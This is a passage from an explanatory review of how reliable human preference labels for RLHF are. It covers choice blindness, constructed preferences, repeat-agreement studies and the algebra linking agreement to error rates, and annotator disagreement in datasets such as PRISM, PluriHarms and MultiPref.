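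Missed swaps have some connection with label quality. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice. In the face experiment, they were also less likely to report one when the faces were similarly attractive. Labels on such close pairs are probably less reliable. To find out how much less, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same pairs again.

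Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This could be mistaken for a flip rate, but people may also disagree because they want different things from an assistant, and we can't separate that from error using the agreement rate alone. If every pair had one right answer, and the participants and the original annotators made independent errors at the same rate, each group would be wrong about a third of the time.

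### What follows for written reasons

Choice blindness weakens written reasons as evidence of why someone chose a response. Even if a justification fits the chosen response perfectly, the person may have come up with it by rereading the response afterwards, and might have justified the other response just as fluently. Developers who train on such critiques may be training partly on what people can find to praise in any response they believe they picked.

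According to Taya and colleagues, Johansson and colleagues suggested that people also make up their explanations of real choices, since these look no different from explanations of swapped ones. But the explanations might look much the same if people remembered their reasons when they could and invented some when they couldn't. Morris and colleagues found that choosers described their own weights better than observers did, which is evidence that people remember something. So are the justifications in Wu's experiment that described a response no longer on the screen.

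### What follows for confirmation steps

Developers might try to catch mistakes by showing annotators their choices and asking them to confirm. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar check online, just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. People rated their agreement with 12 political statements, then saw four of their answers again. They gave a confidence rating for each answer and said whether they wanted to change it. In the main group of 2,472 people, the researchers had moved two of the four answers to the opposite side of the scale.

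People did not correct 55% of the 4,848 altered answers, and they asked to change about 7% of the unaltered ones. If annotators behaved the same way with 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, they would correct 45 of the wrong labels and change 63 of the right ones, leaving 118 wrong. A confirmation step would therefore add more errors than it removed unless more than about 13% of labels were wrong to begin with. This calculation is pessimistic, because some of the 7% may have been real improvements. The researchers also moved answers only slightly past the midpoint, which is easier to miss than a complete reversal.

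Where confirmation works, it catches slips such as misclicks, but an annotator who believed a false answer the first time will probably confirm it. General warnings don't seem to help much either. Sagana and colleagues told some of their eyewitnesses beforehand that procedural errors can occur, but those eyewitnesses did not catch more of the altered decisions in total.

Asking people how confident they are looks more promising. When Argentine participants did not correct an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at similar points on the scale. People apparently trust a wrong record a little less even when they accept it, but the gap is too small to identify individual errors.

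### Whether a swap changes later preferences

When Johansson et al. (2013) asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, people picked the initially rejected faces more often after a swap, and also rated those faces as more attractive. Taya and colleagues point out that in this and an earlier Lund study, people rated each pair immediately after the choice or the explanation, always starting with the face they supposedly chose. The order alone could have raised that face's score and influenced later answers.

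Taya and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the ratings in random order after the last choice, on average about six minutes after the choices. They measured, in standardised units, how much more attractive people found the face they had actually chosen than the one they had rejected. The results below are for the 25 people who rated the faces again about 16 days later.

| After choosing, the person | Gap minutes later | Gap about 16 days later |
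|---|---|---|
| explained nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap weakened people's preferences but did not reverse them on average, and the effect was gone two weeks later. When people explained a choice they had actually made, their preference also became temporarily stronger, so asking for reasons can affect later judgments even without a swap.

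Political studies conflict on how deep such changes go. The Lund group reported that reversed answers shifted voting intentions in Sweden. Grassi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues that found lasting changes in political attitudes. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5% then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers were unaltered. This difference could easily be due to chance.

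Annotators rarely judge the same pair twice, so a shift in how much they like one response would do little harm. It would matter more if someone who had just praised a response for being brief then favoured brevity in later pairs. The face experiments retested people only on faces they had already seen, so they did not test whether a changed preference carries over to new choices.

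## Do people have a preference before they are asked?

People can misreport a preference in a label only if they already had one. Many psychologists think people often form a preference when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. They call this a constructed preference. Political scientists have also found that some people answer questions they have no opinion about, and call such answers non-attitudes. The evidence for both is strongest when the options are unfamiliar or when people have to give a number. People are more likely to have a preference in advance when they know the subject, have a use for the answer, or have made similar choices many times.

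### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets and later to price each bet on its own, by stating the lowest amount for which they would sell the right to play it. One student saw the pair below three times and priced each bet three times. The amounts are in points, which converted to money.

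| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payoff | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a man chose the safe bet all three times but always put a higher price on the long shot.

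No fixed ranking of the bets fits these answers. If a person's lowest selling price for a bet is 550 points, then having 550 points is exactly as good to that person as playing the bet. By his final prices, the long shot was as good as 550 points and the safe bet as good as 400. Since more points are better than fewer, he should have preferred the long shot. With ≻ for "better than" and ∼ for "as good as", his answers form a circle:

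$$\text{safe bet} \succ \text{long shot} \sim 550 \succ 400 \sim \text{safe bet}$$

An experimenter could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buying the safe bet back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points, and she could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how this "money pump" worked, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

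Reversals were very common. In the first experiment, 173 students judged six pairs of bets with imaginary stakes, and 73% of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. When 14 other students played for real money, after long instructions and with reminders of their earlier answers, six always reversed in this way and five sometimes did.

The difference between students' choices and prices was too systematic to be explained by careless answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes reported the opposite by mistake, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No combination of values reproduced the results, and the closest one required mismatches in both directions to be equally common. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher 42.5% of the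 time, and did the opposite only 3.1% of the time.

### Slovic's explanation

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. The student in the example priced the safe bet at 400 points, the most it could pay. A direct choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. One student said the long shot was worth a different amount to him when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

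In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) drew on two decades of such experiments to argue that people build their preferences for complex or unfamiliar options while answering, rather than looking them up on a mental "master list". The way they build them depends on the question. For example, people give more weight to amounts of money when the answer has to be an amount of money. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some of the cash prizes were replaced with things like a dinner for two.

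When people have to choose, they tend to give extra weight to whichever attribute seems most important, partly because that choice is easy to justify. In one problem, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one with a lower cost per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that made the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

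Annotators might similarly favour accuracy more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. If so, developers could get different rankings from the same people depending on whether they train on comparisons or ratings.

People's choices were much more consistent with one another than with their prices. Slovic describes an experiment in which he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices. In the other 90%, people's choices were consistent with one another but not with their prices, usually because they had priced the long shot too high. This is mildly reassuring for RLHF, which mostly uses choices. But the experiment does not show that choices reveal people's true preferences and prices distort them, and Slovic and his colleagues did not conclude that.

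### Arbitrary anchors

Irrelevant numbers can also affect what people say something is worth. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, under rules that could oblige them to buy. Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The students had little idea what the products were worth to them in dollars, but they did know which of two related products they valued more. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

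Later experiments found smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was smaller than the original and not statistically significant. *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) found that an obviously random number did not shift a large sample's valuations of a bottle of wine. An arbitrary number can probably move a valuation in some circumstances, but the original figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

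Anchors of this kind are more of a problem for ratings than for comparisons. If an earlier item leads an annotator to rate each of two responses 20 points too high, both ratings are wrong, but the annotator still picks the same response.

### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers to it were only weakly related to their answers two years later, and about as weakly related to their answers four years later. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the relationship should have been weaker after four years than after two. Converse concluded that some people had fixed views on the question and the rest were answering more or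 less at random.

If some annotators have no preference and pick at random, a reward model cannot detect this from the label totals. Suppose 40% of annotators firmly prefer response A and the other 60% pick at random. A then gets 70% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry model, with β at 1, fits a reward gap of 0.85. It would fit the same gap if every annotator mildly preferred A and chose it 70% of the time. The labels from the 60% are not exactly wrong, because those annotators had no preference to misreport.

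Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, disputed Converse's conclusion, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions and that people's underlying attitudes looked fairly stable once he allowed for measurement error. Unstable answers are therefore weak evidence that a person has no opinion, since someone with a settled view about public housing may still answer differently on two occasions if the question is unclear or their view falls between the available answers.

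### The case for stable preferences

Economists had good reason to resist the idea that preferences are constructed, because their theories assume that people can rank their options. Slovic says that David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier experiments, one of which was that psychologists had run them, and designed their own experiment to avoid these flaws. Preference reversals still occurred. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic reports that, for one pair of bets, 87% of the patrons who had chosen the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

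Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeatedly made the same kind of decision, saw the results and lost money if they were inconsistent. Plott proposed in 1996 that people in an unfamiliar situation act impulsively at first, then discover their underlying preferences through practice, feedback and incentives. On this view, the early inconsistencies are mistakes rather than evidence that people lack preferences.

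The market experiments fit Plott's view, but people may instead have built a consistent preference while learning to stop losing money. Either way, annotators rarely work under such conditions. They see a new item each time and usually don't find out whether the response they chose would have served them better. Someone who uses an assistant daily for the same kind of work gets much more of the experience Plott had in mind.

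Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, argued that researchers had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences when asked to choose, because they had concentrated on how context affects trade-offs between options. In his view, people can be disposed to like something they have never encountered, and learn this only by trying it. A person may sleep best on a medium pillow but be unable to tell in the shop. An annotator might likewise be disposed to prefer an assistant that challenges mistaken assumptions, yet not know it after reading one such response. The preference would then exist before anyone asked about it, but asking would be a poor way to find it.

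### Testing annotators' answers for preferences

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI training data. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them, and they distinguish four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | What it is | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
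|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Different ratings of the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person builds a preference from whatever stands out | Different ratings for equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task or isn't reading carefully | Illogical ratings, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
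| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled | Consistent ratings | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency. A temporal test repeats an item later, and a framing test changes its wording but not its meaning. An order test reverses the order of the two responses. A cross-item test checks whether a person takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

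Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator could pass all four tests and still interpret the question differently from everyone else. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

Most datasets lack the repeated and reworded items that these tests need, so the researchers searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for items that happened to be repeated or similar. Both contain ratings on a scale of about 100 points, not choices between two responses.

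### The same response, rated twice

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people write their own prompts and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number it recorded. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of ratings, at least 15 points apart, that one person had given to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44 such pairs, with an average difference of 35 points, and classified each by hand.

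| Classification | Pairs of ratings | Share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to their "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce such a range. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone else gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which the researchers classified as an artifact. The only pair they considered genuine was 63 and 85, for a response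 that agreed with a political statement about people who lead insurrections.

As the researchers acknowledge, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels, because they kept only pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points. The 44 pairs also come from fewer than 44 items, since someone who rates one greeting 10, 50 and 100 produces three pairs.

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. All 44 pairs failed the temporal test, which is supposed to indicate non-attitudes, so the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences mostly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They regard this as evidence that the categories are meaningful,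 but they classified the pairs partly by type of content.

Some of the differences may also have ordinary explanations. In PRISM, the first prompt in a conversation gets responses from up to four models, and a person might rate a plain greeting lower when a livelier one is next to it. After that, the person sees two responses at a time from a single model, so two identical responses could have appeared together, and comparing their ratings would not measure stability over time. A reply such as "You're welcome!" can also deserve different ratings in different conversations. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating on a scale is more demanding than ranking and adds some noise to each person's answers.

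If an annotator sees no difference in quality between two polite greetings, a random label on that pair does little harm. Arbitrary labels do more harm when the responses differ in ways people would care about if they thought about them.

### The same request in different words

For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and predicted which prompt in each of the other four should seem more harmful. In 281 comparisons of one person's two ratings for an equivalent pair, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the other four pairs, people rated the supposedly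 milder prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

| Equivalent pair | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The largest difference came from someone who rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But embeddings measure similarity of topic and wording, not equivalence, and the researchers made the final decision that two prompts were equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" with the automatic shutdown suppressed. A reader could reasonably see sabotage in the first and reckless engineering in the second. The group as a whole rated the first 15 points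 more harmful, which suggests that many people understood the two prompts differently.

The prompts about apps are better evidence of instability. Their average ratings were almost the same, so neither wording seemed more harmful to the group, yet more than a fifth of people rated the two prompts over 30 points apart. Even these prompts differ in content, since one includes the condition "without exploiting them" and the other is a request for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts ratings at least 15 points apart.

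Inattention may explain part of the result. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks and the remaining participants rated clear cases sensibly. But someone can pass those checks and still misread a few of 150 prompts, especially technical ones. The ratings as a whole are not random. For example, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings on average.

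### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. They then compared verdicts from all annotators with verdicts from only the more consistent half and only the less consistent half. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) with the more consistent half and for 11 (7.3%) with the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two figures. If so, removing the less consistent annotators flips about 11% of verdicts.

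"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this analysis. The researchers did not use repeated or reworded prompts. They grouped the prompts into themes and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

But Li and colleagues wrote prompts on the same subject to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give widely different ratings within a subject. Someone who rates almost every prompt about weapons as dangerous would count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions.

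The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators make the pooled verdict too permissive. But the consistent annotators may be judging mainly by topic, which would lead them to give high ratings to harmless questions about dangerous subjects. A developer who removed the "inconsistent" annotators could then be removing the people who better distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

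Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by these measures would improve one. Their examples show that some people give very different ratings to the same or similar content, but not how often this happens or that those people had no preference.

### When a prior preference is plausible

Annotators are most likely to have a preference in advance when the request is one they might make themselves. A programmer who wants a short fix for a bug, for example, can usually say whether a response provides it. People are also likely to have existing preferences about features they have encountered many times, such as whether a reply is in the right language or puts a long introduction before the answer. People with strong moral convictions probably have preferences in advance too, although in the choice blindness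 experiments some people defended the opposite of views they had just stated.

Factual questions are different because annotators don't need a prior preference for a particular answer. Most people want the correct one, so the difficulty is recognising it. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of value alignment at 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

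However, a general preference does not settle every particular choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said was important before their conversations and the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular response. A person may want responses to be both accurate and kind, but have no view on how much kindness to give up for more accuracy until they have to choose between two responses. In such cases, people are most likely to construct a preference when asked. These cases are common in preference data because two competent responses often differ mainly in their trade-offs.

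Annotators are least likely to have a preference before they are asked when they judge subjects they know little about, such as the danger of a request about reactor chemistry, or when they have to put an exact number on a minor difference. A preference they form on the spot can still be useful for training if they would form much the same one next time. Researchers can test this by showing the same person the same pair again and measuring how often the answer stays the same.

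## How often would the same person give the same answer again?

When people repeat a difficult choice after a few days or weeks, they usually give the same answer between 70% and 80% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about health. The most direct test with AI responses covered only 75 comparisons and found that people gave the same answer 68% of the time. These figures limit how much random error there can be in labels, but the implied error rate depends on whether people waver a little on every item or a lot on some.

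### Repeated comparisons of AI responses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. People could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

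They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 34 of 46 strong first preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%).

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger, because one unusually careless person among the ten could shift the total. A difference of this size between groups of 46 and 29 cases could easily be due to chance, although people ought to be more consistent when their preferences are strong.

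Every first answer in the repeat test favoured one side, so a person who later answered "about the same" counted as inconsistent. People gave that answer in 18% of the study's main judgments. Some of the 24 mismatches may therefore come from people who went from a weak preference to no preference, rather than switching sides.

Larger samples of repeated judgments on AI responses consist mostly of ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), another version of the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues, reports that the same person's ratings of two near-identical exchanges in PRISM differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs.

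### Larger studies of other choices

Health economists use people's choices to work out how they value different states of health, and have tested on a much larger scale whether people repeat those choices. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, interviewed 162 people in China twice, two weeks apart. Each person made ten choices between options that combined a state of health with a length of time, and 76.4% of the choices were the same both times.

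They also report a kappa of 0.528. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

With chance agreement at 50%, 76.4% is a little over halfway from guessing to perfect consistency.

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, Gamper, Holzner and colleagues gave 300 people in Germany and 305 in France 16 choices each, then presented the same choices four to six weeks later. The Germans made the same choice 80.2% of the time (kappa 0.605) and the French 70.6% (kappa 0.411). Gamper and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect stable preferences rather than guesses or passing moods. The health values they estimated from all the choices together were also fairly stable, as one would expect if much of the inconsistency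 is random error that averages out.

Some studies found lower consistency. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9% of repeated choices matched, although participants could also reject both options. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people repeated risky choices between options they had found almost equally attractive. They chose the same way 70.8% of the time, and the paper describes reversal rates of up to a third as common.

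Annotators are similarly consistent in their ordinary work. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people from Prolific label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a message was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People gave the same label 74.2% of the time, even though the study accepted only workers with a perfect approval rate. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably produce a higher figure.

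Researchers rarely measure how often the same person gives the same answer again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this repeat agreement. Most of those that gave the time between repeats had repeated the items within a single session, when annotators might remember their earlier answers.

The number of available answers also matters, because a changed answer is a complete reversal when there are only two options but can be a small shift when there are more. Xie and colleagues asked the same people to value states of health by trading off years of life. Only 59.3% of those answers were identical two weeks later, but the two sets of values correlated at 0.958. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. They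 repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, about two thirds, as in the memory study, but the average change was only a third of a point.

### From repeat agreement to an error rate

Suppose a person has two possible answers and gives their usual one with probability p on each occasion. Their answers match if both are the usual one, which has probability p², or if both are the unusual one, which has probability (1 − p)². Repeat agreement, a, is therefore

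$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Repeat agreement of 68% implies that a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time (p = 0.80). Agreement is lower than p because either of the two answers may be the unusual one. The margin of 57% to 78% corresponds to a p between about 0.69 and 0.87.

The formula assumes that the first answer has no influence on the second. If people remember what they said, they look more reliable than they are. If they have learned something or changed their minds in the meantime, they look less reliable, although neither answer was a mistake when they gave it. 1 − p equals the flip rate only if a person's usual answer is the one they really prefer.

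A more serious problem is that p varies from item to item. Suppose people are certain about half the items and flip a coin on the other half. They repeat all their answers on the first half and 50% on the second, so repeat agreement is 75%. The average p is also 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5. But the formula converts 75% agreement into a p of 0.85, which puts the share of unusual answers at 15% instead of the true 25%.

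The error comes from squaring. When p varies, repeat agreement depends on its average and its variance:

$$a = \bar p^{\,2} + (1 - \bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Any variation in p raises repeat agreement above what the average p alone would produce, so the formula overestimates the average. A person's usual answer is by definition the one they give at least half the time, so p is between 0.5 and 1. In that range, p² + (1 − p)² is at most p. The average p therefore cannot be lower than the repeat agreement, which limits the overestimate.

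| Choices | Interval | Same answer | Possible range of average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Germany (Gamper and colleagues) | 4–6 weeks | 80.2% | 0.80–0.89 |
| Health, China (Xie and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 76.4% | 0.76–0.86 |
| Health, France (Gamper and colleagues) | 4–6 weeks | 70.6% | 0.71–0.82 |
| AI responses, all (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 3 days | 68.0% | 0.68–0.80 |
| AI responses, strong preferences | 3 days | 73.9% | 0.74–0.85 |
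| AI responses, slight preferences | 3 days | 58.6% | 0.59–0.71 |

These ranges leave out sampling error, and those for AI responses are only approximate because people could also answer "about the same". For AI responses overall, people would depart from their usual answer between 20% and 32% of the time.

A developer deciding how many labels to buy needs to know how p varies across items. If p is 0.85 on every item, the majority of five independent answers will match the usual answer more than 97% of the time. But if half the items are coin flips, collecting more answers won't make the majority on those items any less random.

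Asking the same person a third time doesn't distinguish the two cases, because all three answers match 62.5% of the time in both. With four answers, all four match 56% of the time in the mixed case and 53% when p is constant. Researchers would need a very large number of repeats to detect that difference. It is easier to divide the items by something that predicts difficulty, such as how strongly people say they prefer their choice.

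Real items seem to vary in how consistently people answer them. Xie and colleagues found that consistency varied with the severity of the health states but not significantly with the characteristics of the people choosing. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, repeat agreement varied between texts with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, when chance would produce about 11. The 16 annotators varied much less, each repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, a spread not much wider than chance would produce.

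This complicates the common use of repeated items to check annotators' effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes having annotators label some pairs twice, on the assumption that a fully committed annotator will be highly consistent. That is reasonable for easy pairs, but on close ones a careful annotator may be little more consistent than a careless one. A developer who dismissed people for inconsistency could therefore penalise whoever got the hardest pairs.

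### Agreement between different people

Developers report how often different annotators agree much more often than they report how often one annotator gives the same answer twice. In 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported about 73% agreement among the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.

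Later figures are often higher, but they depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% when ties were left out. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained experts with annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, only one group saw a difference. In *TaP* (2025), annotators who could also choose a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. These figures don't show that annotators have improved since 2022, because the pairs also differ, and agreement is high whenever one response is obviously better.

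*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. It uses two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators compared each one. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one annotator on each side thought their preferred response was significantly better.

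The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
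| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. They also found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models predicted about as decisive a preference between two responses when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority verdict.

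The conclusion about tastes is plausible, especially for the pairs with strong preferences on both sides. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and had no repeat judgments to check them against. When two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree about them for some other reason, or for none. Random error alone could also produce a lot of divergence. If all four annotators preferred the same response but each picked the other one 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs. An error rate of 12% would be low compared with those in the repeat studies.

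### Separating inconsistency from real difference

The same level of agreement between people can result from individuals answering inconsistently or from individuals having different preferences. Suppose everyone prefers response A but picks it only 80% of the time. Two people will agree 68% of the time. If instead 80% of people always pick A and 20% always pick B, two people chosen at random will also agree 68% of the time, although nobody has made an error. Only asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, because people will match their own earlier answers 68% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second.

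Most real data lies somewhere between these extremes. If one person picks A with probability p and another with probability q, the chance that they disagree is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{average disagreement with oneself}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{difference between people}}$$

The rate at which two people disagree with each other is the sum of two parts. The first is how often each would contradict themselves, averaged over both people. The second is zero if they have the same tendencies, and grows as their preferences diverge. Subtracting the first part from the total disagreement rate therefore estimates how much their preferences really differ.

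Abercrombie and colleagues found that different people labelling the same texts disagreed 33.3% of the time, and that the same person disagreed with their own earlier label 25.8% of the time. Inconsistency within people could therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them. The share could be very different for preferences between AI responses, where taste matters more. Even for these texts, it might be higher than three quarters if some annotators remembered their first answers and repeated them.

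The subtraction works only when both figures come from the same items. Annotators for *TaP* agreed with one another more often than people in the memory study agreed with themselves. Since people don't know strangers' preferences better than their own, the two studies must have used different pairs or scoring.

Inconsistency has several possible causes, even when both figures are known. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with more than one right answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision.

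Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat agreement would help identify why raters disagree. They expected raters to disagree with each other but stay individually consistent on subjective texts, and to be inconsistent as well on ambiguous ones. Two trained researchers labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly on most of the tasks, and their labels did not predict how well raters agreed with each other or with their own earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues' raters agreed better about the causes of disagreement, with kappas of just under 0.6, but raters can agree on a cause and still be wrong.

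### Errors that repeat

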